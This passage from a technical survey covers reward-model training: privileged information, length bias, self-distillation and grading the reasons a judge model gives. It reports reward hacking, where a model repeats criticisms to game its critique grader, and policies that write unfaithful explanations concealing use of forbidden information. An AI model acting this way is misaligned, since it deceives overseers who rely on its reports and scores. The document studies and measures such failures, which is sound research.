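If the unnamed edits reduced reliance on length as much as the edits based on reasons, the benefit would come from the editor's judgement, and collecting reasons would waste money. If the edits based on reasons did better than the unnamed ones and as well as the fifth model, edited pairs could replace a special loss. The hard chat results suggest that the ties alone might do as well as everything else on length. Reasons would then matter mainly for features that ties can't isolate, such as a confident tone that makes a wrong answer to the right question sound correct.

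## Does information withheld in use leave a trace in the features?

A developer can give extra information to one part of the network during training and remove that part before use, rather than putting a reason into the loss or the comparisons. Any benefit must then come from what the rest of the network learned during training. Provodin and colleagues found little lasting gain from generalised distillation, which passes on only probabilities. If the two parts of the network share features, the extra information can influence the remaining part more directly.

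### A head that absorbs label errors

Collier and colleagues built such a network and called the method TRAM, for "transfer and marginalize". A shared part turns the input into features h, and two output heads predict the label from them. One head also receives the extra information z, such as who gave the label and how quickly. The other receives only h. For a label t of 1 or 0, the loss is

loss = ℓ(t, σ(g(h, z))) + ℓ(t, σ(w · h))

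where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, g is the head with the extra information and w holds the weights of the head without it. The second term adjusts only w. The shared features learn entirely from the first term, through the head that has z. After training, the developer throws that head away and keeps h and w.

For a single example, the push on the shared features is

(t − σ(g)) · (slope of g with respect to h)

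If the label is wrong, an ordinary network that gives it a 10% chance receives a push of 0.90 in the wrong direction, multiplied by the slope. TRAM can avoid this in two ways. If the annotator answers at random, the head with z can learn to ignore h for that annotator, which makes the slope zero. The head can also memorise the mistake from z, and once it gives the wrong label a 99% chance, a push of only 0.01 remains.

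An experiment on artificial data by Collier and colleagues shows the trace directly. An annotator gave random answers 30% of the time, and only one of two networks received an input, z, that identified those answers. The researchers then froze the features of both networks and fitted a new, simple classifier to each, without z. The classifier built on the features of the network trained with z agreed with the best possible classifier 96.7% of the time, and the other one 91.0%.

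The gains on real data were smaller and harder to attribute. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people, the extra information was the annotator's identity, reaction time and experience. TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%, but so did distilling an ordinary network into a copy of itself, with no information about annotators. On a relabelled version of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, TRAM reached 72.5% and plain self-distillation 72.6%, up from 71.7%. Combining TRAM with distillation reached 73.8%, so the two gains were at least partly separate. In Provodin and colleagues' tests, using zeros in place of z had worked just as well.

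One text-based test involved detecting toxic comments, and z listed which of 24 identities, such as "female" or "Christian", a comment mentioned. Average accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.2%. Mentions of identity are an obvious candidate for a spurious feature, but the test did not measure how much the classifiers relied on them.

### When the information gives the label away

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues varied z to test what makes it useful. Wherever an annotator had supplied a wrong label, they used it, so only 35.4% of the CIFAR-10H labels were right. CIFAR-10N is similar, but its annotator information is averaged over batches of images. In the ImageNet version, other neural networks supplied the labels, and z described those networks and their confidence. The table gives TRAM's accuracy on correctly labelled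 test images.

| Extra information in training | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.0 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Real information about the annotator | 64.9 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Whether the label is wrong | 63.3 | 87.9 | 53.6 |
| The label itself | 38.3 | 48.9 | 41.0 |
| Whether the label is wrong and, if so, the label | 67.8 | 89.3 | 56.5 |
| Real information plus a random code for each image | 66.8 | 83.9 | 53.9 |

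When z contained the label, accuracy on CIFAR-10H fell to 38.3%, far below ordinary training. The head that received z soon predicted every training label, right or wrong, by copying it from z. This left almost no training signal for the shared features, so they learned little about the images. Including the label in z only where it was wrong had the opposite effect, because the head could use z to fit the wrong labels while the features kept learning from the correct ones.

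The damage depended on how the information entered training. In generalised distillation on CIFAR-10H, the student reached 44.5% accuracy when its teacher received the labels, 45.4% when the teacher received the real annotator information, and 47.9% when the teacher received neither. A teacher that copies the labels passes them on to the student, which still has to predict them from the images.

Rationales are risky because they can reveal the verdict. For example, "B names three animals and the user asked for two" reveals that B lost. If a reward model used TRAM with such rationales, the head that read them could predict most verdicts without any features of the responses, and the features would be worse as a result. A safer signal would name the criterion, such as "followed the instruction", but not which response met it. This prediction is based on experiments on images. A pretrained language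 model starts with much better features than the networks in those experiments had, so the loss might be smaller.

The problem doesn't arise when the model has to predict the rationale, because the features must then supply the information in the rationale. This may be one reason the agents in "Tell me why!" benefited from predicting explanations.

The random codes contain no information about the annotator or the image. They only give the head an easy way to memorise each example, yet they added 1.9 points on CIFAR-10H. On CIFAR-10N, the real information added nothing to ordinary training, and the random codes then added 3.4 points. So a gain from TRAM does not by itself show that the network learned anything from the content of the extra information.

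Network size also changes the result. A larger head for z improved accuracy by absorbing more of the errors. Enlarging the shared part improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, because the features gained enough capacity to memorise the errors. Collier and colleagues found that TRAM gains less when a network is too small to memorise errors. A large reward model that sees each comparison only once might also memorise few errors, in which case TRAM would have little memorisation to prevent.

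### Random errors and shared biases

Protecting features from errors does not necessarily shift reliance from length to quality. In the two-feature model, random labels mostly shrink both weights together, so their ratio stays about the same. To shift reliance, TRAM would have to separate annotators who judge differently.

Suppose most annotators judge by quality and the rest by length. A head that receives the annotator's identity as input can learn both patterns. The head that remains in use is trained without that input, so it learns the average of the two, like the student in generalised distillation. The bias towards length therefore returns even if the shared features represent quality perfectly. Those features also have to represent length, because the first head uses it to predict the choices of annotators who judge by length.

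The developer could instead keep the first head and always set z to an annotator who judges by quality. Someone would then have to decide which annotators judge that way.

### A length head that developers discard

A reward model can also put an unwanted feature into a separate head and drop that head's output, without averaging it back in. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for length. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same shared features, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. A second term steers length into the length head:

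|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across the responses in a training batch. The term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. A quality head that always output zero would satisfy both of these terms, so the researchers also fix the size of each head's weights. When the model is in use, only the quality head scores responses.

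Anyone can count the words in a response, so length is not privileged information. After training, ODIN discards the head that learned to reward length. Unlike TRAM, ODIN also lets both heads adjust the shared features.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The quality head's scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with length. These are its accuracies on held-out comparisons:

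| Reward model | All comparisons | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

With ODIN, overall accuracy fell by less than a point, but accuracy rose by 6.1 points on pairs where the preferred response was shorter. ODIN was still wrong on more than half of those pairs. The figures imply that its quality head favoured the longer response about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators whose labels it had learned from.

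The near-zero correlation doesn't reveal this because it compares responses to different prompts. A quality head can give long and short responses similar scores across the whole dataset and still score the longer of two answers to the same question higher. An editing test on pairs of answers would show whether it does.

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues point out that ODIN's quality head learns only what length cannot explain. Where longer answers are often better, the length head therefore captures some real quality that the quality head misses. If quality and length were perfectly correlated, no score could reward quality and have zero correlation with length. ODIN therefore depends on data in which longer answers are not always better.

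The results for policies are also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that, at a given answer length, policies trained against the quality head won more comparisons than policies trained against an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty or capped rewards were used with the ordinary model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that another group's version of ODIN, trained on WebGPT, won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. The two findings do not directly conflict, because that group compared the policies after a fixed amount of training, when their answers differed in length.

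*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses a network to split the representation of a response into a part that should be free of bias and a spurious part before training the reward model. A reward model trained only on the first part had much higher worst-case accuracy than one trained on both. This fits the idea that a reward model will use a spurious feature if it is available, and that removing the feature works better than expecting the model to ignore it.

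### Annotator identity in preference data

Annotator identity is the easiest privileged information to obtain for a reward model because annotation platforms already record it, but ordinary training doesn't use it. *PEBS* (2026) notes that a single reward model can have high overall accuracy and still predict individual annotators poorly, and it fits a separate score calibration for each annotator.

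A common approach gives every annotator k a reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, describes a parameter β that is larger for annotators whose choices follow the underlying reward more closely. In the notation used here:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β_k · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

In the two-feature model, β_k scales the weights on quality and length equally, so it can represent a careless annotator but not one who cares too much about length. Calibrating the scale of the scores has the same limitation.

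Reliability can still affect reliance indirectly, by changing how much each annotator's labels count. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the chance that each label is correct. If the model currently gives the labelled winner a probability p, and the annotator is right a share η of the time, that chance is

c = p · η / (p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η))

Training then moves the model towards c instead of 1, and each annotator's η becomes the average c of their labels. The two steps alternate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also alternates between inferring the true preferences and estimating each annotator's reliability.

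Cao and colleagues trained policies directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and win rates on a standard chatbot test rose by up to 7.0 points. They did not measure reliance on any feature. A reward model trained this way could end up with a stronger bias, because c depends on the model's current prediction. For example, the reward model with equal weights on quality and length gives the response that is better by 1 but shorter by 3 a 27% chance of winning. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.7 correctly picks it. Then c is 0.46, so the model is trained towards 0.46 instead of 1, and the gap between its prediction and the target shrinks from 0.73 to 0.19. Labels that contradict the length bias would look like mistakes, and the annotators who gave them would look unreliable. A written reason such as "shorter, but the only correct answer" might prevent this, because it suggests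 that the annotator was paying attention.

### A teacher that has the solution

Much of the recent evidence on whether the content of privileged information matters comes from on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a way of training language models to solve problems. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, so its advantage comes from information in its prompt, usually a worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026) report in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the field had produced more than two hundred works by August 2026.

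The student first writes an answer to a problem. The teacher then receives the problem, the solution and the student's answer, and at every position in that answer it gives a probability for each possible next token. The teacher writes nothing itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising, on average over positions,

Σ p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student)

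where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives "12" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 40%. The teacher, which has the solution, gives them 95% and 5%. The loss at this position is 0.33, and the next update makes "12" more likely. (In practice, developers cap each token's contribution so that a few tokens don't dominate.) This is generalised distillation applied to every token, except that the student's own attempts decide what the teacher comments on.

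In these experiments, the teacher often has a second advantage, which is that developers run it in thinking mode and the student without it. Models such as Qwen3 can either produce a long thinking trace before answering or answer directly. A student that improves may have learned from the solution, or it may have picked up habits the same model already shows in thinking mode. Telling these apart requires an experiment in which the teacher still uses thinking mode but isn't given the solution.

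*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, October 2026), an audit from Meta, made this comparison with three sizes of Qwen3. When students took competition mathematics tests without a thinking trace, those taught by teachers without the solution scored higher, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. The 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. When students used a thinking trace, the differences were small and went both ways.

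The teachers could use the solutions. On problems that the four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 12 attempts, the right solution raised accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2%, while a solution to a different problem raised it only to 1.7%. But little of this benefit reached the student. Provodin and colleagues found the same pattern with online shoppers and heart patients.

In the tests without thinking, students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points after 20 updates but had fallen behind by update 100. The second view predicts the early lead but not the later loss.

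### Studies that find some benefit

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, wrote six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. They compared teachers given each version with a teacher given no solution. With thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points from a teacher with nothing extra, 1.7 from one with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 from one with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full trace added 2.0 points after 50 updates. By 100 updates, every SmolLM3 student they compared was worse than the original model, although the full trace made the decline smaller.

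*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over the same three sizes of Qwen3 that Meta used. With thinking on, accuracy was 53.5% before training, 55.4% after training with a teacher that wasn't given the solution, and 56.2% with one that was. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on the teacher having the solution. The table shows how many points the solution added in each comparison.

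| Study | Student | Thinking on in the test | Thinking off in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Agarwal | Qwen3, three sizes | small, mixed | −1.4, −15.2, −8.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full trace | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.6 | −10.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full trace | SmolLM3-3B | +2.0 | −10.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, average of three sizes | +0.8 | – |

Giving the teacher the solution helps a little, if at all, when students think first, and can do a lot of harm when they answer directly. Part of that harm may reflect shorter answers rather than worse reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen students that did best without thinking wrote longer answers, and that grading only the first 4,000 or so tokens reversed the ranking. A teacher without the solution may encourage the student to work through the problem in writing, which a teacher with the solution has less need to do.

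The strongest evidence that the solutions' content matters comes from Purified OPSD, a modified method that Qiu and Agarwal also tested. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on having the solution. The teacher and student both used thinking mode, so without the solution they would have been identical and the student would have learned nothing. Students trained this way ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while those trained with the standard method ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below. Solutions can therefore teach something, but the benefit depends on how training uses them, which is the third view.

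How much of the solution the teacher receives also matters. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens, which named a strategy, framed the problem or gave only its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points at four billion parameters and 1.6 at eight billion, and the answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution. At 1.7 billion, the full solution was best. These figures use each student's best checkpoint on each test, which inflates all of them. They also compare hints with solutions, not with an uninformed teacher, so they show which content works better but not whether any is necessary.

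Larger benefits appeared where the information came from a stronger model. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* trained models to plan trips and handle customer service requests by calling software tools. The extra information was the sequence of actions that a much stronger model had taken, or a hint based on it. A teacher that saw this information and a student that didn't shared their weights and trained together, so the teacher could learn to use the information while the student learned to do without it. This worked better than the usual method of imitating the stronger model and then applying reinforcement learning, even when that method also had access to the stronger model's reasoning. Smaller models rarely succeed at such tasks on their own, so the actions gave them information that they might not have gained from more practice. Annotators' reasons could be similarly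 useful for judgments that a reward model can't yet make.

### A matched test for reward models

All these students solve problems rather than score responses, and the audits measured how often the students were right, not which features they relied on. The audits therefore can't show whether a rationale would make a reward model give less credit for length. Withheld information might transfer more easily to a judge than to a solver, because a judge only has to recognise a good answer, while a solver has to produce every step of one.

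In one test that comes closer to judging, Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether a partial answer was correct so far. Even with the full solution, the teacher caught only 13% to 26% of the answers that contained an error. But unlike a worked solution, an annotator's rationale often points out mistakes in the answer being judged.

In a matched test, the student would be a generative reward model that writes an assessment of two responses. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, would supply probabilities for every token of that assessment. The developer would train four versions of the student, giving the teacher the annotator's rationale for that pair in the first, no rationale in the second, a rationale from another pair in the third, and only the name of the criterion in the fourth. The comparisons, number of updates and thinking modes would be the same throughout. Every version would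 also learn from the preference labels, because a teacher with no rationale and the same thinking mode as the student would otherwise give the student nothing to learn.

None of the four versions would receive a rationale in use. The developer would add filler to test responses and measure how much each version's preference changed, at several points in training and with several amounts of data. Comparing the first version with the second and third would isolate the effect of the rationale's content, and the fourth would show whether rationales do harm by revealing the verdict. The timing of any difference would matter as much as its size, since Meta's students led early but later fell behind.

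Retraining the last layer of each version on balanced pairs would then show whether the features themselves had changed. Robert and Qader would add a replication outside the Qwen family, because even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' scores.

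## Do the reasons a reward model gives drive its verdict?

A developer can grade a generative reward model's reasons against human critiques, as well as grading its verdicts. The critiques are available only in training, but the model still writes reasons when it is used, so any improvement is harder to interpret. The model may now rely on different features, or it may do better only because it works more carefully before answering. It may also have learned to write better reasons that have little effect on its verdicts.

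### Why outcome-only training tolerates bad reasons

Outcome-only training is fairly safe in mathematics, where a bad argument rarely produces the right number. It is less safe for comparisons, which have only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs might reason soundly on 60% and guess on the other 40%, in which case a quarter of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

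Training also reinforces correct verdicts that come with unsound reasons. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several judgments of the same pair and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight judgments pick the right response, but only three of the six give a sound reason. All six get the same score, so training reinforces them equally. If all eight pick the right response, the model learns nothing from them, however much their reasons differ.

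Wang and colleagues developed RM-NLHF, a method that gives a reward model extra reward for matching a human critic's arguments. They first measured how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques, using HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons whose annotators also wrote their reasons. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a generative reward model with seven billion parameters. On mathematics problems, right answers with flawed working were extremely rare.

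A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so some of these critiques may have been sound but different. Others were plainly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model picked the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but it cited the answer's structure and said that both were factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

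### How RM-NLHF grades a critique

Two language models graded critiques more accurately when they compared each critique's core arguments with those of the human critique than when they were just asked whether the critique was correct. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 right to 45, and GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, improved from 24 to 42. The researchers used GPT-5 mini for training.

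The comparison produces a score S, which balances two shares: how many of the model's arguments match the human critic's, and how many of the human critic's arguments the model found. Suppose the human critic made two main points and the model makes three, one of which matches. The shares are 1/3 and 1/2, and S, their harmonic mean, is 0.4. If two arguments match, S is 0.8. The reward is then:

| Judgment | Reward |
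|---|---|
| Badly formatted | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, S of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, S above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

λ is a number between 0 and 1. A lucky guess still earns 1, but a right verdict with a good critique earns more.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the reward model's critique. At every training step, MetaRM first learns from the pairs that have human critiques and then scores the reward model's critiques of the pairs that don't. With human critiques for half of HelpSteer3, this worked about as well as having them for all of it. A MetaRM trained only at the start became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus on the half with human critiques and ordinary rewards on the other half did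 worse than ignoring the human critiques.

In the main experiment, which used 164,000 comparisons, the bonus raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4% (the paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%). A policy trained against this model won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons with one trained against an outcome-only version. It also wrote shorter answers, which would make sense if the reward model rewarded length less.

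The outcome-only model's critiques more often used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed", while the RM-NLHF model's critiques more often used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". This difference in wording may or may not reflect a difference in how the models reach their verdicts.

The reward model also learned to exploit the grading. When the researchers scored it only on how many of the human critic's points it found, it learned to produce far too many criticisms. With the balanced score, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism over and over, so they told the grader to check for repetition.

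### Matching reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, grade reasons more strictly. They had GPT-5 split each human critique in HelpSteer3 into single points, leaving out vague remarks and repetitions. The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model matches these reasons to the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad reason can't earn credit for several. A model's rationale consistency is the average, over all comparisons, of

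(total score of the best possible matching) / (number of human points)

In one comparison, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing a game in advance. The human expert preferred response B, noting that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 picked B and made three of these four points, for a score of 75%. The smaller o3-mini also picked B, but it cited the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and scored 0%.

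Across the dataset, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure. A low score doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is bad, since its reasoning may identify real flaws the annotator missed.

The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training, but these experiments involve no hidden goals or attempts to deceive.

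To train a reward model, they multiply the quality of its reasons by the correctness of its verdict:

reward = [Σ P(k) · match(k) / (number of human points)] · (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Here match(k) is 1 if the model's kth reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the human critic made four points, and the model's first, third and fourth reasons match. The sum is 1 + 2/3 + 3/4, or 2.42, and dividing it by the four human points gives a reward of 0.60 for a right verdict. If the third, fourth and fifth reasons matched, the reward would be 0.36, because the formula gives a higher reward when the important reasons come first. A correct guess with no matching reasons earns 0, whereas in RM-NLHF it earns 1.

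The researchers then measured rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on creative writing, which a different group of annotators had judged.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the model praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons about format, length or tone became more common. A developer who tracked only verdicts would have missed this, because both models earned almost the same reward for verdicts throughout training.

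Grading the reasons raised consistency by 0.12 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 on creative writing. The smaller gain could easily be noise, since the creative writing set has only 207 examples. The model still scored 0.085 higher on creative writing than the outcome-only model, so outside its training data the main benefit was avoiding the drop that outcome-only training causes.

### Better verdicts

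Grading the reasons also made the verdicts more accurate. The table shows accuracy in percent for two base models, each trained on the same comparisons with and without this grading.

| Base model | RM-Bench: verdicts only | RM-Bench: verdicts and reasons | JudgeBench: verdicts only | JudgeBench: verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

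These averages don't show whether the models relied less on style, because reliance on style can change a lot while RM-Bench's overall score barely changes. The models may also have learned things from the human points that they could not learn from the labels, such as how to check a program for errors.

The researchers then trained policies against the two versions of the larger reward model and tested them on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% when trained against the version whose reasons had been graded and 62.0% when trained against the outcome-only version. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The gain was clearer in creative writing, even though the reward model's reasons had improved less there. The researchers suggest that creative writing prompts often contain requirements, such as word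 limits, that an outcome-only reward model fails to check.

### Reciting good reasons and judging as before

Even if all these results are correct, the reasons may not drive the verdict. A model that writes its reasons first still has both responses in its input when it reaches the verdict, so it can base the verdict directly on the responses.

The two-feature model makes the problem clear. Suppose the judge's verdict depends on the balance of its written reasons, m, and on length:

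gap = u · m + w · length

m is 1 when the reasons favour a response and −1 when they favour its rival. Suppose the reasons are always right, and in every training pair the better response is also longer by 1. The gap is then u + w, so training on verdicts determines only the sum of the two weights, as it did with quality and length. If each weight is 0.5, a response that the reasons favour but that is shorter by 3 has a gap of −1. The judge would explain correctly why the shorter response is better and then pick the longer one 73% of the time.

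This judge would improve with more training pairs in which the better response is shorter, because the verdict reward would then favour u over w. Its reasons are already perfect, so grading them more strictly wouldn't help.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. They concluded that training has to reward the verdict as well. Their combined reward discourages such contradictions, but the model gets the same reward whether it used its reasons to reach the verdict or reached it separately.

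Agreement between reasons and verdict doesn't show that the reasons came first, either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges to write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before. A critique written after the verdict can't have caused it, unless the judge had already worked out the critique before writing anything.

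Training with judges that gave the verdict first also produced the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was clearest with the weaker of the two judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead the judge to a wrong verdict. If so, written reasons do affect a weak judge's verdicts, but sometimes make them less accurate.

### When the grader can read only the text

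In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show that grading explanations can make them less honest. They studied policies explaining their own answers rather than judges explaining their verdicts. The prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B an algebra problem, a "math book" containing the solution, and an instruction not to use it. Replacing the solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 18.1 points, so the model had been using it. But the share of explanations that disclosed this changed by only 1.6 points.

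When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while admissions of using the solution fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The reward model gave lower scores to correct answers that admitted using the solution, but it could not detect this use when the explanation left it out.

The researchers also trained policies on the reward model's rankings. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information but the explanation didn't mention it. The second task was to choose a pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession without relying on stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations when using the larger of two reward models and a majority vote over 16 samples.

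| Policy | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 39.0 | 26.0 |
| Trained with a reward model that receives evidence of the model's behaviour | 34.3 | 15.2 |

For the last row, the researchers removed the forbidden information and had the model answer again. If the model had given the right or stereotypical answer only when it had that information, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used it. The reward model could then penalise that use. This reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two versions of the remedy.

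A grader that matches a judge's reasons to human critiques has the same limitation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a model that reads only the text can't tell genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A judge that favours long answers could pick the longer one, list the points a human critic would probably make, and earn the full reward whenever the longer answer was better.

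The remedy might also work for judges. A developer could shorten the winning response without removing anything useful and run the judge again. If the verdict changed, the developer would know that length had influenced it, regardless of the reasons the judge wrote.

### Changing the evidence

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons depend on the responses. Their method, DeCert, needs no human critiques, unlike R-Align, which compares a judge's reasons with a reference explanation. Language models check whether the responses support each of the judge's claims, whether the reasons cover the important issues, and whether the claims together support the verdict. When several judgments reach the same correct verdict, training favours the best-supported judgment over the worst-supported one.

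Sun and colleagues then edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important fact. With DeCert, the share of cases in which a Llama-based judge updated its reasons rose from 64.5% to 88.9%, and the share in which it repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The judge's reasons therefore follow the evidence more closely, but Sun and colleagues say they have not established that its verdict depends on those reasons.

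Judges often favour whichever response comes first or second, and order is a good spurious feature to test because swapping two responses changes nothing else. Sun and colleagues also measured how often their judge was right in both orders. When they added pairs of judgments with the same right verdict but reasons of different quality to outcome-only training, that share rose from 46.7% to 52.9% of comparisons on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The training did not include swapped responses.

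This suggests that supervising reasons can make verdicts less dependent on a spurious feature, though some of the gain may have come from more training pairs or higher overall accuracy. The gain also doesn't require the verdict to depend on the written reasons. As with the agents in "Tell me why!", learning to produce good explanations may have improved the features that the verdict uses directly.

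### Changing the reasons

The more direct test is to change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends this for reasoning in general: if a model depends on a step, altering that step should predictably affect the output. *LIFT* (2025) uses a formula for the size of the effect, which for a judge would be:

influence = log p(verdict | responses, reasons) − log p(verdict | responses, altered reasons)

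If changing a reason lowers the probability of the original verdict from 90% to 30%, the influence is 1.10. If the probability falls only to 88%, the influence is 0.02.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested a similar question in law by asking seven open-weight models to decide legal questions and name the statute or precedent behind each decision. The models named the right one in 67% to 100% of cases. The researchers then replaced it with an unrelated authority, kept the facts the same and read the developing verdict from the models' internal states. The verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one benchmark, 30% to 77% on two others and 43% to 50% on a fourth. Larger models did not close the gap between naming the right authority and relying on it. The facts alone may sometimes have been enough to decide a case, but that would still mean the cited authority did not drive the verdict.

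These models were not reward models, and evidence about judges mostly comes from changing something other than the written reasons, such as made-up labels on the responses. Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels for the author's education or the date could shift verdicts without being mentioned in the reasons, and *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same for labels identifying the writer as human. The written reasons may still have had some influence on the verdicts.

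In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to make the verdict depend on the reasons. Their judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. It then has to score the summaries from these notes alone, without changing them. This made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. The idea resembles ReCouPLe, which ties a score to the stated reason. However, a biased judge could still be selective about what it puts in the notes.

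Another approach is to reward the dependence itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene, and uses the reward

(1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

where dep is 1 if completing the reasoning changes the decision that the model would have made with its reasoning cut short. *CRoS* (2026) warns that models can exploit rewards of this kind. They can put less useful information in their reasoning, so that their answers become closer to guesses and change more often when part of the reasoning is missing. If the reward comes from planting errors instead, they can learn to stop correcting mistakes. A measure of dependence may therefore be more trustworthy as a test than as a training reward.

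A good judge also shouldn't accept every planted reason. If the altered text falsely says that response A contains a fake citation, the judge should reject the claim. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts faulty reasoning into a model's thinking, treats a correction as faithful only if the model states it openly. The same distinction between stated and silent corrections would work for judges.

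### What would settle the point

Length can affect a judge's verdict directly or through the reasons it gives, for example when it calls a padded answer "more comprehensive". An experiment could separate these effects by adding filler to one response and having the judge compare the new pair twice. The first time, the judge writes new reasons before its verdict. The second time, it continues from the reasons it wrote for the original pair. Any change from the original verdict the second time must come directly from the responses, and the difference between the changes in the two runs shows how much of the effect depends on the reasons.

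A third run would keep the responses the same but replace the reasons with equally fluent ones for the opposite verdict. The numbers in the table are invented. They show changes in the log odds of picking the padded response or, for the third run, of keeping the original verdict.

| Change | Outcome-only judge | Judge that recites good reasons | Judge whose reasons drive its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
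| Filler added, new reasons | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Filler added, original reasons kept | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
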